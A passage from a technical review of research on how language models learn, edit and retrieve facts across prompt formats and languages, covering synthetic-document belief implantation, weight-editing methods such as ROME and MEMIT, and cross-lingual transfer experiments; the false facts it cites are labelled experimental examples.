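In a footnote, Allen-Zhu and Li mention one result with a second language. Translating English biographies into French to vary the training text raised accuracy to about 40%, roughly as much as five rewordings did. The French text was extra training material, so this was not a cross-lingual transfer test. The result suggests that the model could make some use of a French version of a fact, although they give no details of the experiment.

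Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. This would not be easily explained if variety only strengthened each fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) suggest in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that models separately learn how to respond to a type of prompt. They trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of invented countries, one using only statements and the other using five forms, including questions and dialogues. They then trained both copies identically on new countries, using only statements.

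| Prompt about a new country | Statements only at first | Five forms at first |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

The first copy failed even when the only change was a colon in place of "is". Its score on the list form, which begins with a dash, stayed at zero after four times as much training on the new facts. The second copy's training mentioned these countries only in statements and included no prompts that began with a dash, yet it answered almost perfectly.

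The earlier facts did not have to be true. When Jang and colleagues first trained a model on wrong capitals, it later answered 64% of the list prompts about new countries correctly. After earlier training on currencies, the figure was 90%. The earlier facts were useless for the new questions, so the model had carried over a way of responding to such prompts.

These experiments also come close to measuring token overlap directly. The researchers tried 16 prompts on models without the varied practice and counted how many of the last words before the answer matched the training sentence. The models were right 2% of the time with one matching word, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage to the start of the prompt made no difference.

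The same paper shows that the missing answers were in the model, even though results like these look like strong evidence for surface association. Jang and colleagues took the model's internal state just before it answers "The capital of X is" and used it to replace the state for the list prompt. The score on the list prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%. Because the transplanted state might already have contained the answer, they also calculated a general shift between the two kinds of state without using the facts themselves. Adding this shift gave a score of 92.1%. A shift calculated from birth years gave 91.0% for capitals.

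So the first copy had learned the capitals, but the colon prevented it from retrieving them. This doesn't prove that it represented what a capital is, but anyone who saw only the zero would have concluded that it had learned only a fixed sentence. The main results come from a model with 410 million parameters, though the basic contrast also appeared in several others with up to 1.5 billion. The contrast might be weaker in large models already trained on nearly every kind of question.

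In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when a question needs two facts. For example, they taught models which protein an embryo produces and which drug acts on that protein, then asked which drug acts on the protein the embryo produces. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled the individual facts 97% to 100% of the time, but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions correctly.

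The researchers then copied the model's representation of the starting item from one layer, or stage of its computation, into another. This added no new information, yet accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers searched for the layers where copying worked best. Still, many of the failures occurred because facts were in the wrong layer for further reasoning. Berglund and colleagues' chatbots may have scored low for a similar reason, since they could recall the descriptions much better than they could act on them.

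### From documents to practical tasks

Synthetic document fine-tuning varies the wording much more. One language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treat an invented claim as true. Researchers then fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they used 40,000 documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

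One of the false claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They used another model to judge whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and left out unclear cases.

Models trained on the documents usually applied the false facts in all three kinds of task, except for the most absurd facts. This is a large change of format, since the training texts read like web pages and the tests included practical tasks with tools. AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method, mostly failed these tests, even when it could change one particular statement of the fact.

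Token overlap explains some of these tasks better than others. A link between "cake" and "450°F" would be enough to get the number into the oven's code, but the maintenance budget is a sum of money, and to estimate it the model has to work out that hotter ovens wear out sooner. The model may write "450°F" in its reasoning first, so the link could supply the starting point, but the model must still draw the right conclusion from it. In another case, a false law of gravity affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

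Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions were used to generate them, starting with plain paraphrases of a single text. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but a large difference when the model had to use the fact in an estimate or a task. Paraphrases may therefore be enough for recall, but to use a fact in new situations, the model needs texts that use it in different ways.

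Whether a model uses a claim it was trained on can still depend on the format of the request. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law applied this law to physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as the error. The model evidently had access to both the false law and the correct one.

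*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compared facts taught by training on documents with facts supplied in the prompt. An ordinary model will often go along with a false statement in its prompt, but it nearly always mentions where the statement came from. To get a model to treat such a statement as its own knowledge, Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand different facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag.

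One example fact was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The test question asked how high above sea level Canada's capital is, without mentioning New York or mountains. On estimates and questions about consequences, the model used facts from the tag in its prompt nearly as often as separate models used facts they had learned from documents. The exception was events after the model's original training data ended. On practical tasks, the model more often revealed that the fact came from the prompt. Facts learned from documents also held up better when a user objected.

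These results qualify the comparison by Lampinen and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on facts worked less well than putting them in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues trained on a limited number of sentences about each fact, while Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of varied documents. With that much material, trained facts can be about as flexible as facts in the prompt, and sometimes more stable.

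Like Jang and colleagues, Sutradhar and Roger found that practice with some facts improved the handling of others. On simple questions about new facts, the original model used the fact without citing the prompt in 9% of responses. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

Both studies describe tests in English, the language of their documents. Their experiments don't show whether a Korean request for oven code would also produce 450°F.

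### Reading the same-language test

According to the two-test table, a surface association should fail when the shared words disappear, and meaning should pass. The second prediction holds up fairly well. The effects that remained in Meinke and Evans's experiments are hard to explain by a direct link between two words, and the bakery budgets are even harder. It remains unclear whether that meaning is tied to English.

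A failed transfer test is much less reliable evidence than a passed one. A colon in the prompt, a reversed sentence or a second step of reasoning can bring the score close to zero even when the model knows the fact. Before attributing a failure to surface association, a researcher should check that the model can answer the same kind of prompt about facts it learned in other ways.

A cross-lingual test needs the same check. If a model reads English statements about Pangolin and then gets a task in Arabic, both the language and the format have changed, and GPT-3 scored only 17% when the format alone changed. A low score in Arabic should therefore be compared with the score on the same task in English, not with how well the model can recite the English statements.

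## Does a fact edited in one language change in the others?

A fact edited in one language usually changes only partly in the others. When researchers use an English sentence to change a fact in a model's weights, the new answer often appears in German or Spanish, but much less often in Chinese or Thai. Edits transfer between languages more easily when the model receives them as text along with the question, with its weights left unchanged.

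Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model through a small, targeted update to its weights or memory. It suits a cross-lingual test because the researcher chooses which fact to change and in which language. The new statement is often false, such as "Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft", so other training text is unlikely to contain it.

### How an edit works

Most editing methods treat a fact as a subject (Steve Jobs), a relation (worked for) and an object (Apple). An edit replaces the object.

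ROME, a widely used method, first locates the layers that supply the fact. Researchers interfere with the model's internal states while it completes "Steve Jobs worked for" to find which layers the answer "Apple" depends on. These are often in the middle of the model.

Part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table, as Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, explain. The layer turns the subject into a vector k, called the key. It then multiplies the key by a matrix of weights, W, to get a second vector v, the value, which carries information about the object:

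v = W k

ROME looks for a new value, v*, that makes the model answer "Microsoft". It then computes a change to the weights that produces this value while disturbing other facts as little as possible:

ΔW = r (kᵀ C⁻¹) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k), where r = v* − W k

r is the new value minus the old one. The matrix C summarises the keys in a large collection of text, and it reduces the change's effect on keys that other facts use. Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly r, so the edited layer now returns v* for Steve Jobs.

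MEMIT, a later method, edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a restriction meant to leave existing knowledge unchanged.

Researchers then test the edited model in four ways:

- Reliability: the model completes "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft".
- Generality: it gives the same answer when the question has a different wording.
- Locality: its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
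- Portability: it can reason from the new fact, for example to name the state where Steve Jobs's employer has its headquarters.

Other methods don't change the model's weights. SERAC keeps the edits in an external memory, and a classifier decides whether a new question concerns one of them. IKE places the new fact in the prompt, together with examples of how to use such facts. If an IKE edit made in English works for a Chinese question, the model can evidently use an English statement in its prompt to answer in Chinese, but this doesn't show how it stores facts in its weights.

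### English edits and Chinese questions

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, ran an early comparison of these methods. They had GPT-4 translate 1,037 English test cases into Chinese, and human translators corrected about 6% of the translations. They tested seven editing methods on four 7-billion-parameter models. Baichuan2-7B did best of the four in both languages, and the table gives the share of its answers that were exactly correct after edits in English.

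| Method | Reworded question, English | Reworded question, Chinese | Reasoning from the fact, English | Reasoning from the fact, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 59.9% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| MEMIT | 73.2% | 11.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| IKE | 70.3% | 95.9% | 37.5% | 42.4% |

When facts were edited in English by changing the model's weights, its answers in Chinese mostly did not change. Edits made in Chinese transferred no better to English. After MEMIT edits in Chinese, the model answered 89% of reworded Chinese questions correctly but only about 1% of the English ones.

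The Chinese scores are higher on F1, a looser measure that gives partial credit for each token an answer shares with the correct one. MEMIT reached 32%, but a method called KN reached 20% without producing any exactly correct answers in Chinese, so much of MEMIT's score probably comes from chance matches.

IKE's success shows that the model could use the edits to answer in Chinese. SERAC also keeps edits outside the weights, but on another model it answered 83% of reworded English questions correctly and only 3% of the Chinese ones. Its classifier may have failed to match Chinese questions to edits stored in English.

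ROME and MEMIT scored close to zero on the reasoning questions even in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that most editing methods memorise superficial changes in wording, and the English results alone support this.

Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) objected in *CLM-Bench* that translated tests contain few people, places and idioms that matter to Chinese speakers. They compiled 1,010 facts in Chinese, many about Chinese history and literature, then added English versions. They used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits at once in Llama 3 8B and measured how many tokens of the new answers the model got right.

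| Language of the edits | Chinese answers | English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 20% |
| English | 44% | 75% |
| Both | 63% | 73% |

The MEMIT edits probably did not transfer between English and Chinese in either direction, although the scores make it look as though more than half of the effect of the English edits reached Chinese. With another method, PMET, the model scored 42% to 43% in Chinese and about 20% in English, whatever the language of the edits. PMET therefore seems to have changed almost nothing, and these figures are probably what an unedited model would score.

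Documents are a more realistic source of new facts than single sentences. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built DocTER, a benchmark of 3,000 English and 1,000 Chinese articles that ChatGPT wrote in the style of newspapers such as *The Guardian*. The articles are about false claims, for example that Lyon's twin city is Manila. The cross-lingual test gives a model an article in one language and checks whether it then assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one in the other language.

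Edits made from documents were often weak even when tested in the same language. On the model InternLM-7B, MEMIT succeeded for 99.6% of facts given as bare statements, but for only 54% when a program extracted them from articles. Ordinary fine-tuning on the articles succeeded for 46%. Documents also did worse than bare facts in the cross-lingual test, and English documents tended to give better results than Chinese ones. Low cross-lingual scores for document edits therefore partly reflect how poorly the model learned the facts in the original language.

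### Which languages an edit reaches

The pattern is clearer when more than two languages are compared. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 2 7B in English and tested it in eleven other languages. The table shows F1 scores for MEMIT and for a weak form of fine-tuning that scored only 53% even in English. The fine-tuning scores are a rough estimate of what a model scores without a successful edit.

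| Test language | Weak fine-tuning | MEMIT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 40% | 65% | 25 |
| French | 40% | 62% | 22 |
| Spanish | 39% | 59% | 20 |
| Vietnamese | 46% | 61% | 15 |
| Turkish | 37% | 49% | 12 |
| Russian | 40% | 45% | 5 |
| Thai | 36% | 36% | 0 |
| Chinese | 52% | 52% | 0 |

All five languages with a clear gain use the Latin script. Vietnamese and Turkish are not related to English, so relatedness to English can't fully explain the gains.

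Some of this pattern may come from names, which often keep their English spelling in German but not in Thai. An edit that only links the spellings of two names could therefore get a full score in German.

Verma and colleagues found a similar order of languages in Llama 3.1 8B. After AlphaEdit changed facts in English, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for 97% of them in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. These figures are higher than the exact-answer scores above partly because the model only has to prefer the new answer, not produce it. The last three are hard to interpret because a heavily disturbed model with no preference would score about 50%.

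Whether an edit transfers between languages doesn't depend only on whether they share a script. *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (Beniwal et al., 2024) compared edits across English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Bengali and Gujarati, the last three of which each have their own script. In one setting, English edits scored 87% on equivalent prompts in English, 90% in French, 76% in Hindi, 85% in Bengali and 56% in Gujarati. In two other settings, every pair of languages scored exactly 52.05% and no unrelated answers changed. Those edits probably did nothing, which would make 52% the score of an unedited model. Against that baseline, the English edits in the first setting barely transferred to Gujarati but transferred to Bengali almost as well as to French. However, only 72% of unrelated English answers stayed the same after these edits, so some of the apparent transfer could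 be a side effect of this wider disruption.

### Shared vocabulary and consistent answers

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, studied whether models give the same answers in different languages before any edit, and whether this consistency predicts which languages an edit will spread to. They gave models the same questions in up to 53 languages, with about ten possible answers per question, and had the models rank the answers by probability.

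Their measure, RankC, compares the two rankings of the answers to a question. For each position j, P@j is the share of the top j answers that the two languages have in common. RankC is a weighted average:

consistency = w₁ P@1 + w₂ P@2 + ... + w_N P@N, where w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + ... + e⁰)

N is the number of possible answers. With three answers, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a model ranks Steve Jobs's possible employers as Apple, Microsoft, Google in English and as Apple, Google, Microsoft in Spanish. The top answer matches, half of the top two match, and all of the top three match, so the score is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. If the Spanish ranking began with Microsoft and then Apple, the score would be about 0.33. RankC for two languages is the average of these scores over all questions. It includes agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones.

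Consistency was low, averaging 25% across language pairs in BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters. A fivefold increase in BLOOM model size raised consistency by only about 2 percentage points, although larger models answered more factual questions correctly.

Qi and colleagues then looked for properties of languages that correlate with consistency. They measured the vocabulary overlap between two languages as the number of tokens they share in parallel texts, divided by the number that occur in either. For three models and 53 languages, the correlation between overlap and consistency was 0.69 to 0.74. To check that this didn't depend on their own questions, they measured overlap again on a separate set of translated texts, and the correlation was still 0.61 to 0.65. Consistency correlated less with family relationship between languages (0.28 to 0.40) and with similarity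 of grammar (0.14 to 0.22).

They suggest that facts may spread between languages in a shallow way, through shared tokens. For example, when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b answered "London" in Russian but "Moscow" in Ukrainian. The two languages share most of their tokens overall, but these two questions shared only 17%.

The correlation fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Languages that share many tokens often share names, topics and sources too. Shared tokens could also raise RankC directly. A model that gives "Google" a high probability whatever the question may rank it high in every language that spells it the same way, even if it has stored no facts about Steve Jobs. Testing for a causal effect requires changing the tokens while keeping everything else the same.

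The researchers' own editing experiment complicates the shallow explanation. They used ROME to insert six false facts into BLOOM-3b in English, then tested the edits in two languages with high RankC scores with English (Spanish and Vietnamese) and two with low scores (Hungarian and Greek). They chose facts whose subject and object had the same tokens in every language, so even the Greek sentences contained "Steve Jobs" and "Microsoft" in Latin letters. For three of the facts, the table shows the new answer's share of the model's combined score for the old and new answers.

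| Edit in English | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hungarian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs: Apple to Microsoft | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| IBM Connections: IBM to Adobe | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Sandy Bridge: Intel to Samsung | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The edits transferred fully to Spanish and Vietnamese, but in Hungarian and Greek the old answer still ranked above the new one. The other three facts showed the same pattern. Shared names were therefore not enough for an edit to transfer, since an edit that merely tied the tokens for "Steve Jobs" to the token for "Microsoft" should have worked in Greek as well.

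Six facts and four languages are a small sample. BLOOM's training languages also include Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek, so the model may have failed in Hungarian and Greek because it had learned too little of them to process the words around the names.

### One stored fact or two copies

A model that gives the same answer in two languages may still hold two copies of the fact, for instance if it learned Bach's birthplace once from Japanese text and again from Hebrew text. Ifergan and colleagues used edits to look for such copies in several models with 7 billion parameters, drawing on about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts. In each language, they picked 500 facts that the model knew, replaced the answers with false ones, and looked for the translated false answers in the other languages. Their measure of sharing between languages A and B is

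sharing(A, B) = edits in A that also change the answer in B / edits that succeed in A

They compared this with consistency, the share of facts the model knows in A that it also knows in B. In BLOOM, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, but sharing averaged 8.4%. In Mistral 7B, a mainly English model, consistency between languages with the same script was 55% and sharing was 38%.

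Consistent answers in two languages are a poor guide to whether a model uses the same stored fact for both. Models gave consistent answers more often between a Cyrillic-script language and a Latin-script one than between two Cyrillic-script languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, yet edits spread more readily among the Cyrillic-script languages. In most of the models, answers in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic also agreed with one another fairly often, with little sign that these languages shared stored facts.

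Some edits carried over between languages with different scripts. In BLOOM, 28% of edits made in Italian also changed the answer in Hindi. Further training on English and Hebrew raised Mistral's transfer rates between the two languages several times over, but they remained low. After this training, 10% of Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of English edits carried over to Hebrew.

On average, the models could recall 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best single language. They would recall considerably more in each language if every fact they could recall in one language were available in all of them.

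A successful transfer is fairly good evidence that two languages share at least some of the machinery behind an answer, provided that the transfer doesn't come from the names. A failed transfer is weaker evidence that the model stores two copies of the fact. The model might store the fact once and reach it by different routes from English and Hebrew, and the edit might have changed only the English route. The edit might also have left the old fact in place and added something that overrides it when the prompt is in English. In either case, the Hebrew answer would stay the same even though both languages originally relied on the same stored fact.

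### Does a failed edit describe the model or the method?

ROME's formula gives a reason to suspect the method. The key k comes from an English prompt, and nothing in the calculation comes from any other language. The same formula also gives the effect on a translated prompt. If the Hindi version produces the key k₂, the edit changes the layer's output by

ΔW k₂ = α r, where α = (kᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

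α is 1 if the Hindi key is identical to the English one, in which case the Hindi prompt receives the whole change, and close to 0 if the keys have little in common. In one of the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Verma and colleagues found an average α of 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu. On average, a Hindi prompt received about one fortieth of the change the edit made in English.

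They also identify a second obstacle. When they made the same edit directly in Hindi, the method produced a change r₂ that pointed in a largely different direction from the English change r. To measure this, they split r₂ into a part that runs along r and a part at right angles to it:

r₂ = γ r + r₂⊥

The gap between what the Hindi edit would do and what the English edit actually does is then

gap² / |r|² = (γ − α)² + |r₂⊥|² / |r|²

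A stronger English edit could correct the first term, which is an error of size, but not the second, which is an error of direction. For Hindi, γ averaged 0.23 and the part at right angles averaged 0.90 times the length of r. These averages make the first term about 0.04 and the second about 0.81, so nearly all the gap is an error of direction.

Choosing the wrong layer does not explain this result. For each of 82 facts, the researchers picked the best of seven layers, using information from the target language that a real editor would not have. The part at right angles was still 0.77 to 0.80 times as long as r.

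However, the Hindi edit is only one way to get the right answer in Hindi, so an edit in a different direction may still work. The error of direction was just as large for German, at 0.91, although ROME's English edits made the model prefer the new answer for 73% of facts in German and only 50% in Hindi. Across individual cases, the size of the gap correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.22) with how much worse an English edit did than an edit in the target language.

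The researchers also trained the model to give translated facts more similar internal representations. This raised α for Hindi from 0.025 to 0.62, but the success rate of English edits in Hindi only rose from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu but fell from 73% to 61% in German. Making the English edit reach a prompt in another language is therefore not enough to change the answer.

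Hu, Zhou and Xiao draw a stronger conclusion from similar measurements, which they take to suggest that models keep knowledge in separate regions for each language. In Llama 3 8B, the weight changes for Chinese and English edits were almost at right angles, with a similarity of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When they edited in both languages together, the weight change was almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes.

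The second finding follows largely from how MEMIT works, which makes it less informative. MEMIT's formula adds up a contribution from each edit, so two batches of unrelated English edits should combine in much the same way. The low similarity would be more informative if compared with the similarity between two English edits that insert the same fact in different words. Both measurements describe what MEMIT wrote into the model, which may differ from how the model stores what it learned in training.

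Verma and colleagues are more careful, writing that their results do not rule out shared multilingual representations and that the layer a method edits may not be the one where the model stores the fact.

BLOOM processes text from left to right, so a sentence that begins with "Steve Jobs" produces the same key for that name whatever language follows. Where Qi and colleagues' Greek sentences began with the same name as the English ones, the edit must have applied in full, yet the model still ranked the old answer higher. In those cases, the failure may lie in a later step, where the model turns information about the subject into an answer, and would not show that the model keeps a separate Greek entry for Steve Jobs.

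The poor reasoning scores in English show the same difficulty without any translation. An edited model that can't draw simple conclusions from the new fact in English probably hasn't stored it the way it stores ordinary facts. Slocum and colleagues' results with false facts support this, since training on many documents produced beliefs that models applied in practical tasks, while editing with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

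However, Ifergan and colleagues also made their edits by fine-tuning the middle layers, without ROME's formula, and the results of the different methods correlated at 0.87. The pattern across languages is therefore not specific to ROME's formula. But their fine-tuning used a single prompt for each fact, so it could tie the new answer to an English wording in the same way.

The method alone also cannot explain why the same English edit carries over to German but not to Thai. The difference must come from something else, such as the model's representations, the tokens, or the way researchers score the answers. Editing experiments are therefore better evidence of which languages are closely connected in a model than of how much of its ordinary knowledge they share.

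### Edits that do cross

Some methods carry edits across languages more successfully. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) describes LangEdit, which changes the model's weights. In one experiment, the researchers edited models only in English, for instance to say that Carl Sagan worked at the BBC, and then asked in Spanish, "Dónde trabajó Carl Sagan?" They report that edited facts can spread to languages not used in the edits, so weight edits do not always fail to transfer. In this example, however, the name and the answer are spelled the same in both languages.

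Wu, Ding and colleagues got the strongest results by training the model to use edits across languages. Their method, X-KDE, first fine-tunes the model on examples that pair a new fact in one language with a question in another. Some questions don't concern the new fact, so the model also learns when to ignore it. A second stage trains the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, because it might otherwise reply in English or spell out an English answer by sound.

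When facts in Llama 2 7B were edited in English, X-KDE reached an F1 score of 95% on Chinese questions, compared with 68% for IKE and 52% for MEMIT. On Chinese questions that required reasoning from the new fact, it reached 77%, compared with 52% for MEMIT. It also did well in the languages to which MEMIT's edits hardly transferred, with 90% in Thai and 89% in Russian. Across all eleven languages other than English, X-KDE averaged 89% and MEMIT averaged 56%.

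X-KDE keeps its edits in an external memory and gives the model the relevant one along with each question. Its results show that the model can connect an English statement with a Chinese or Thai question, even when the names are in different scripts. A simple inability to understand or answer in those languages is therefore unlikely to explain the failures of weight edits. Because X-KDE doesn't edit the weights, its results don't show that a fact stored there becomes available in every language.

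A good part of this success came from practice with cross-lingual examples. When the researchers left them out of the training, the score on Chinese questions fell from 95% to 77%, although the model still received the new fact in its prompt. Jang and colleagues found a similar effect within English, where practice with some facts taught a model to answer new kinds of prompts about other facts. A model may need to learn how to use a fact across languages separately from learning the fact itself.

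## Do facts trained in one language become available in another?

Some do. In tests of ordinary training, as opposed to knowledge editing, the best recent models give the right answer in a second language for about three quarters of the facts they get right in the first. These models reason in writing before they answer, which helps considerably. Small models do much worse, and transfer is weaker between languages with different scripts.

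To measure transfer between languages, a researcher has to make sure that the model was trained on the fact in only one language. The surest way is to invent the fact. Other options are to delete a real fact from the training text in the second language, or to look for facts that people have written about in only one language.

### Invented people with translated names

In a 2024 birth-year test, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 to make up names such as MysticDawn and gave each person a random birth year between 1991 and 2010. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat until it answered more than 90% of the training questions correctly. The training texts gave MysticDawn's birth year in English and separately stated that the German form of the name was MystischerMorgen. The test asked in German when MystischerMorgen was born.

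Scores across the nine languages averaged 9.6%, compared with 5% for guessing. German (18%) and Polish (16.5%) were highest, and Arabic (4%) was lowest. All the scores are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 questions per language. If so, the scores for Japanese (7%), Hebrew (6.5%) and Arabic could all be due to chance.

The low cross-lingual score may have little to do with language. The question takes two steps, from MystischerMorgen to MysticDawn and from MysticDawn to the year, and the model did no better than guessing on a comparable two-step question in English, about two people born in the same year. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text raised its score only from 5% to 6%, but it scored 100% with both facts in the prompt. Four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored between 3.5% and 8% without the facts in the prompt.

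The model seems to have trouble getting from one name to the other. When the researchers trained it to write out the intermediate step in the English task, it never named the right person, although in another task it recalled individual birth years about 90% of the time. The reversal curse may also have made the cross-lingual test harder, because the sample training text gives the English name and asks for the German one, while the test question starts from the German name.

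In another version of the cross-lingual test, the researchers put the translation right beside the name, as in "The birth year of MysticDawn (German: MystischerMorgen) is 1992." The German name is then almost next to the year, so a surface association between the two would be enough to answer the question. Yet the average rose only to 11.4%, and the German score stayed at 18%. A lack of shared tokens can't explain these failures. The German question was worded differently from the English training sentence, and Jang, Kim and Lee's experiments in English showed that even replacing "is" with a colon can stop a small model from retrieving a fact.

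The names may explain why the model did slightly better across languages than within English. They consist of ordinary words, so a model can often translate one like "MysticDawn" without having learned the translation, but it can't tell from two people's names that they were born in the same year.

Llama 2 is now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. But Dai, Rao and colleagues still found the weakness at two-step questions in 2026, in small models with up to 8 billion parameters. A clearer test of transfer would use facts that take only one step to recall.

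### Deleting facts from Persian text

The Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues uses such facts. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on about 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They then trained it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some of the original data to keep its English from degrading. Persian uses a form of the Arabic script and shares almost no vocabulary with English.

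The researchers chose 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, birthplaces and company headquarters. They prepared several versions of the Persian text and trained a separate model on each:

- In the mildest version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Einstein and physics.
- In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject, such as Einstein.
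- In another, they replaced each of those sentences with a neutral one that contained the name, so that the model still saw how Persian writes it.
- As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random, but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

They tested a model by putting the right answer and four wrong ones into Persian sentences written by a native speaker, and taking the most probable option as its choice. This meant the model never had to write an answer in Persian. The table shows the results when the wrong answers resembled the right one.

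| Persian training text | Reduction in text | All facts, in Persian | Facts it got right in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences deleted | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with both halves deleted | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Sentences with the subject deleted | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
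| Sentences with the subject replaced | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

The random deletions did no harm, so the drop from 46.6% to 32.4% comes from losing the facts, not from having less Persian to learn from.

After the strict deletion, the model got 258 of the 500 facts right in English. In Persian it got 103 of those 258 right, which is the transfer score of 39.9%. It also got 59 of the other 242 right in Persian (24.4%), about the rate of a model with no Persian training.

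The evidence for transfer is the difference between 39.9% and 24.4%. The difference is only 3.4 points for the model without Persian training, and it should be similar in both models if it arose only because some facts are easier to guess in any language.

The transfer score overstates how many facts crossed, because it includes lucky guesses. If t is the share of the 258 facts that the model really carried over, and it guessed the rest correctly 24.4% of the time, then

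0.399 = t + (1 − t) × 0.244

which gives t ≈ 0.21, or about a fifth. This is probably a little low, since some of the 258 English answers were lucky guesses too. If the model guesses correctly in English 20% of the time, the share of known facts that crossed rises to about a quarter.

The strict deletion also means that a model trained on this text has never seen Einstein's name in Persian letters, so it may have learned the fact but fail to recognise whom the sentence is about. Adding the neutral sentences, which contain the names, should have helped, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. Oji and colleagues suggest that seeing a name repeatedly in empty sentences may have given the model a shallow, Persian-only representation of the person, or that so much repetition made the model worse in general.

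This result reversed when the researchers tested the models with questions and answers instead of statements. The model trained on the neutral sentences then averaged 31.1%, and the one that had never seen the names averaged 28.2%. It therefore remains unclear how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar names.

Another comparison suggests that familiar names may matter. A model trained only on the complete Persian text scored 35.0%, while the model trained first on English and then on the same Persian text scored 46.6%. English knowledge may be easier to use once a model has been trained on the names in Persian. However, the second model also had far more training overall, which could account for some of its lead.

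### Hard and easy wrong answers

Oji and colleagues also ran the test with easier wrong answers, drawn at random from the answers to other questions of the same kind. An invented item that roughly follows their rules illustrates the difference. The question is where the Persian poet Omar Khayyam was born, and the right answer is Nishapur.

| Version | Options |
|---|---|
| Hard | Nishapur, Mashhad, Tus, Sabzevar, Isfahan |
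| Easy | Nishapur, Salzburg, Honolulu, Málaga, Ulm |

A model that only associates Khayyam with Iran will always get the easy version right, but has just a one in five chance of getting the hard version right. A researcher who used only the easy version would wrongly conclude that the model had carried Khayyam's birthplace over from English.

After the strict deletion, the transfer score was 49.9% with easy wrong answers and 39.9% with hard ones. The difference was largest for the 114 facts about Persian subjects, at 55.2% with easy wrong answers and 25.0% with hard ones. Even the model without Persian training scored 44.2% on these facts with easy wrong answers. The 25.0% is shaky, though, because it represents only six correct answers out of the 24 Persian facts that the model got right in English.

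Tests without multiple-choice options can have a similar flaw. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a model that correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili. The researchers take this kind of result as a sign that models often store facts separately for each language. But an Arabic question about someone with an Arabic name hints at the answer, so the model may have done better in Arabic partly by guessing.

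### Well-known subjects cross more easily

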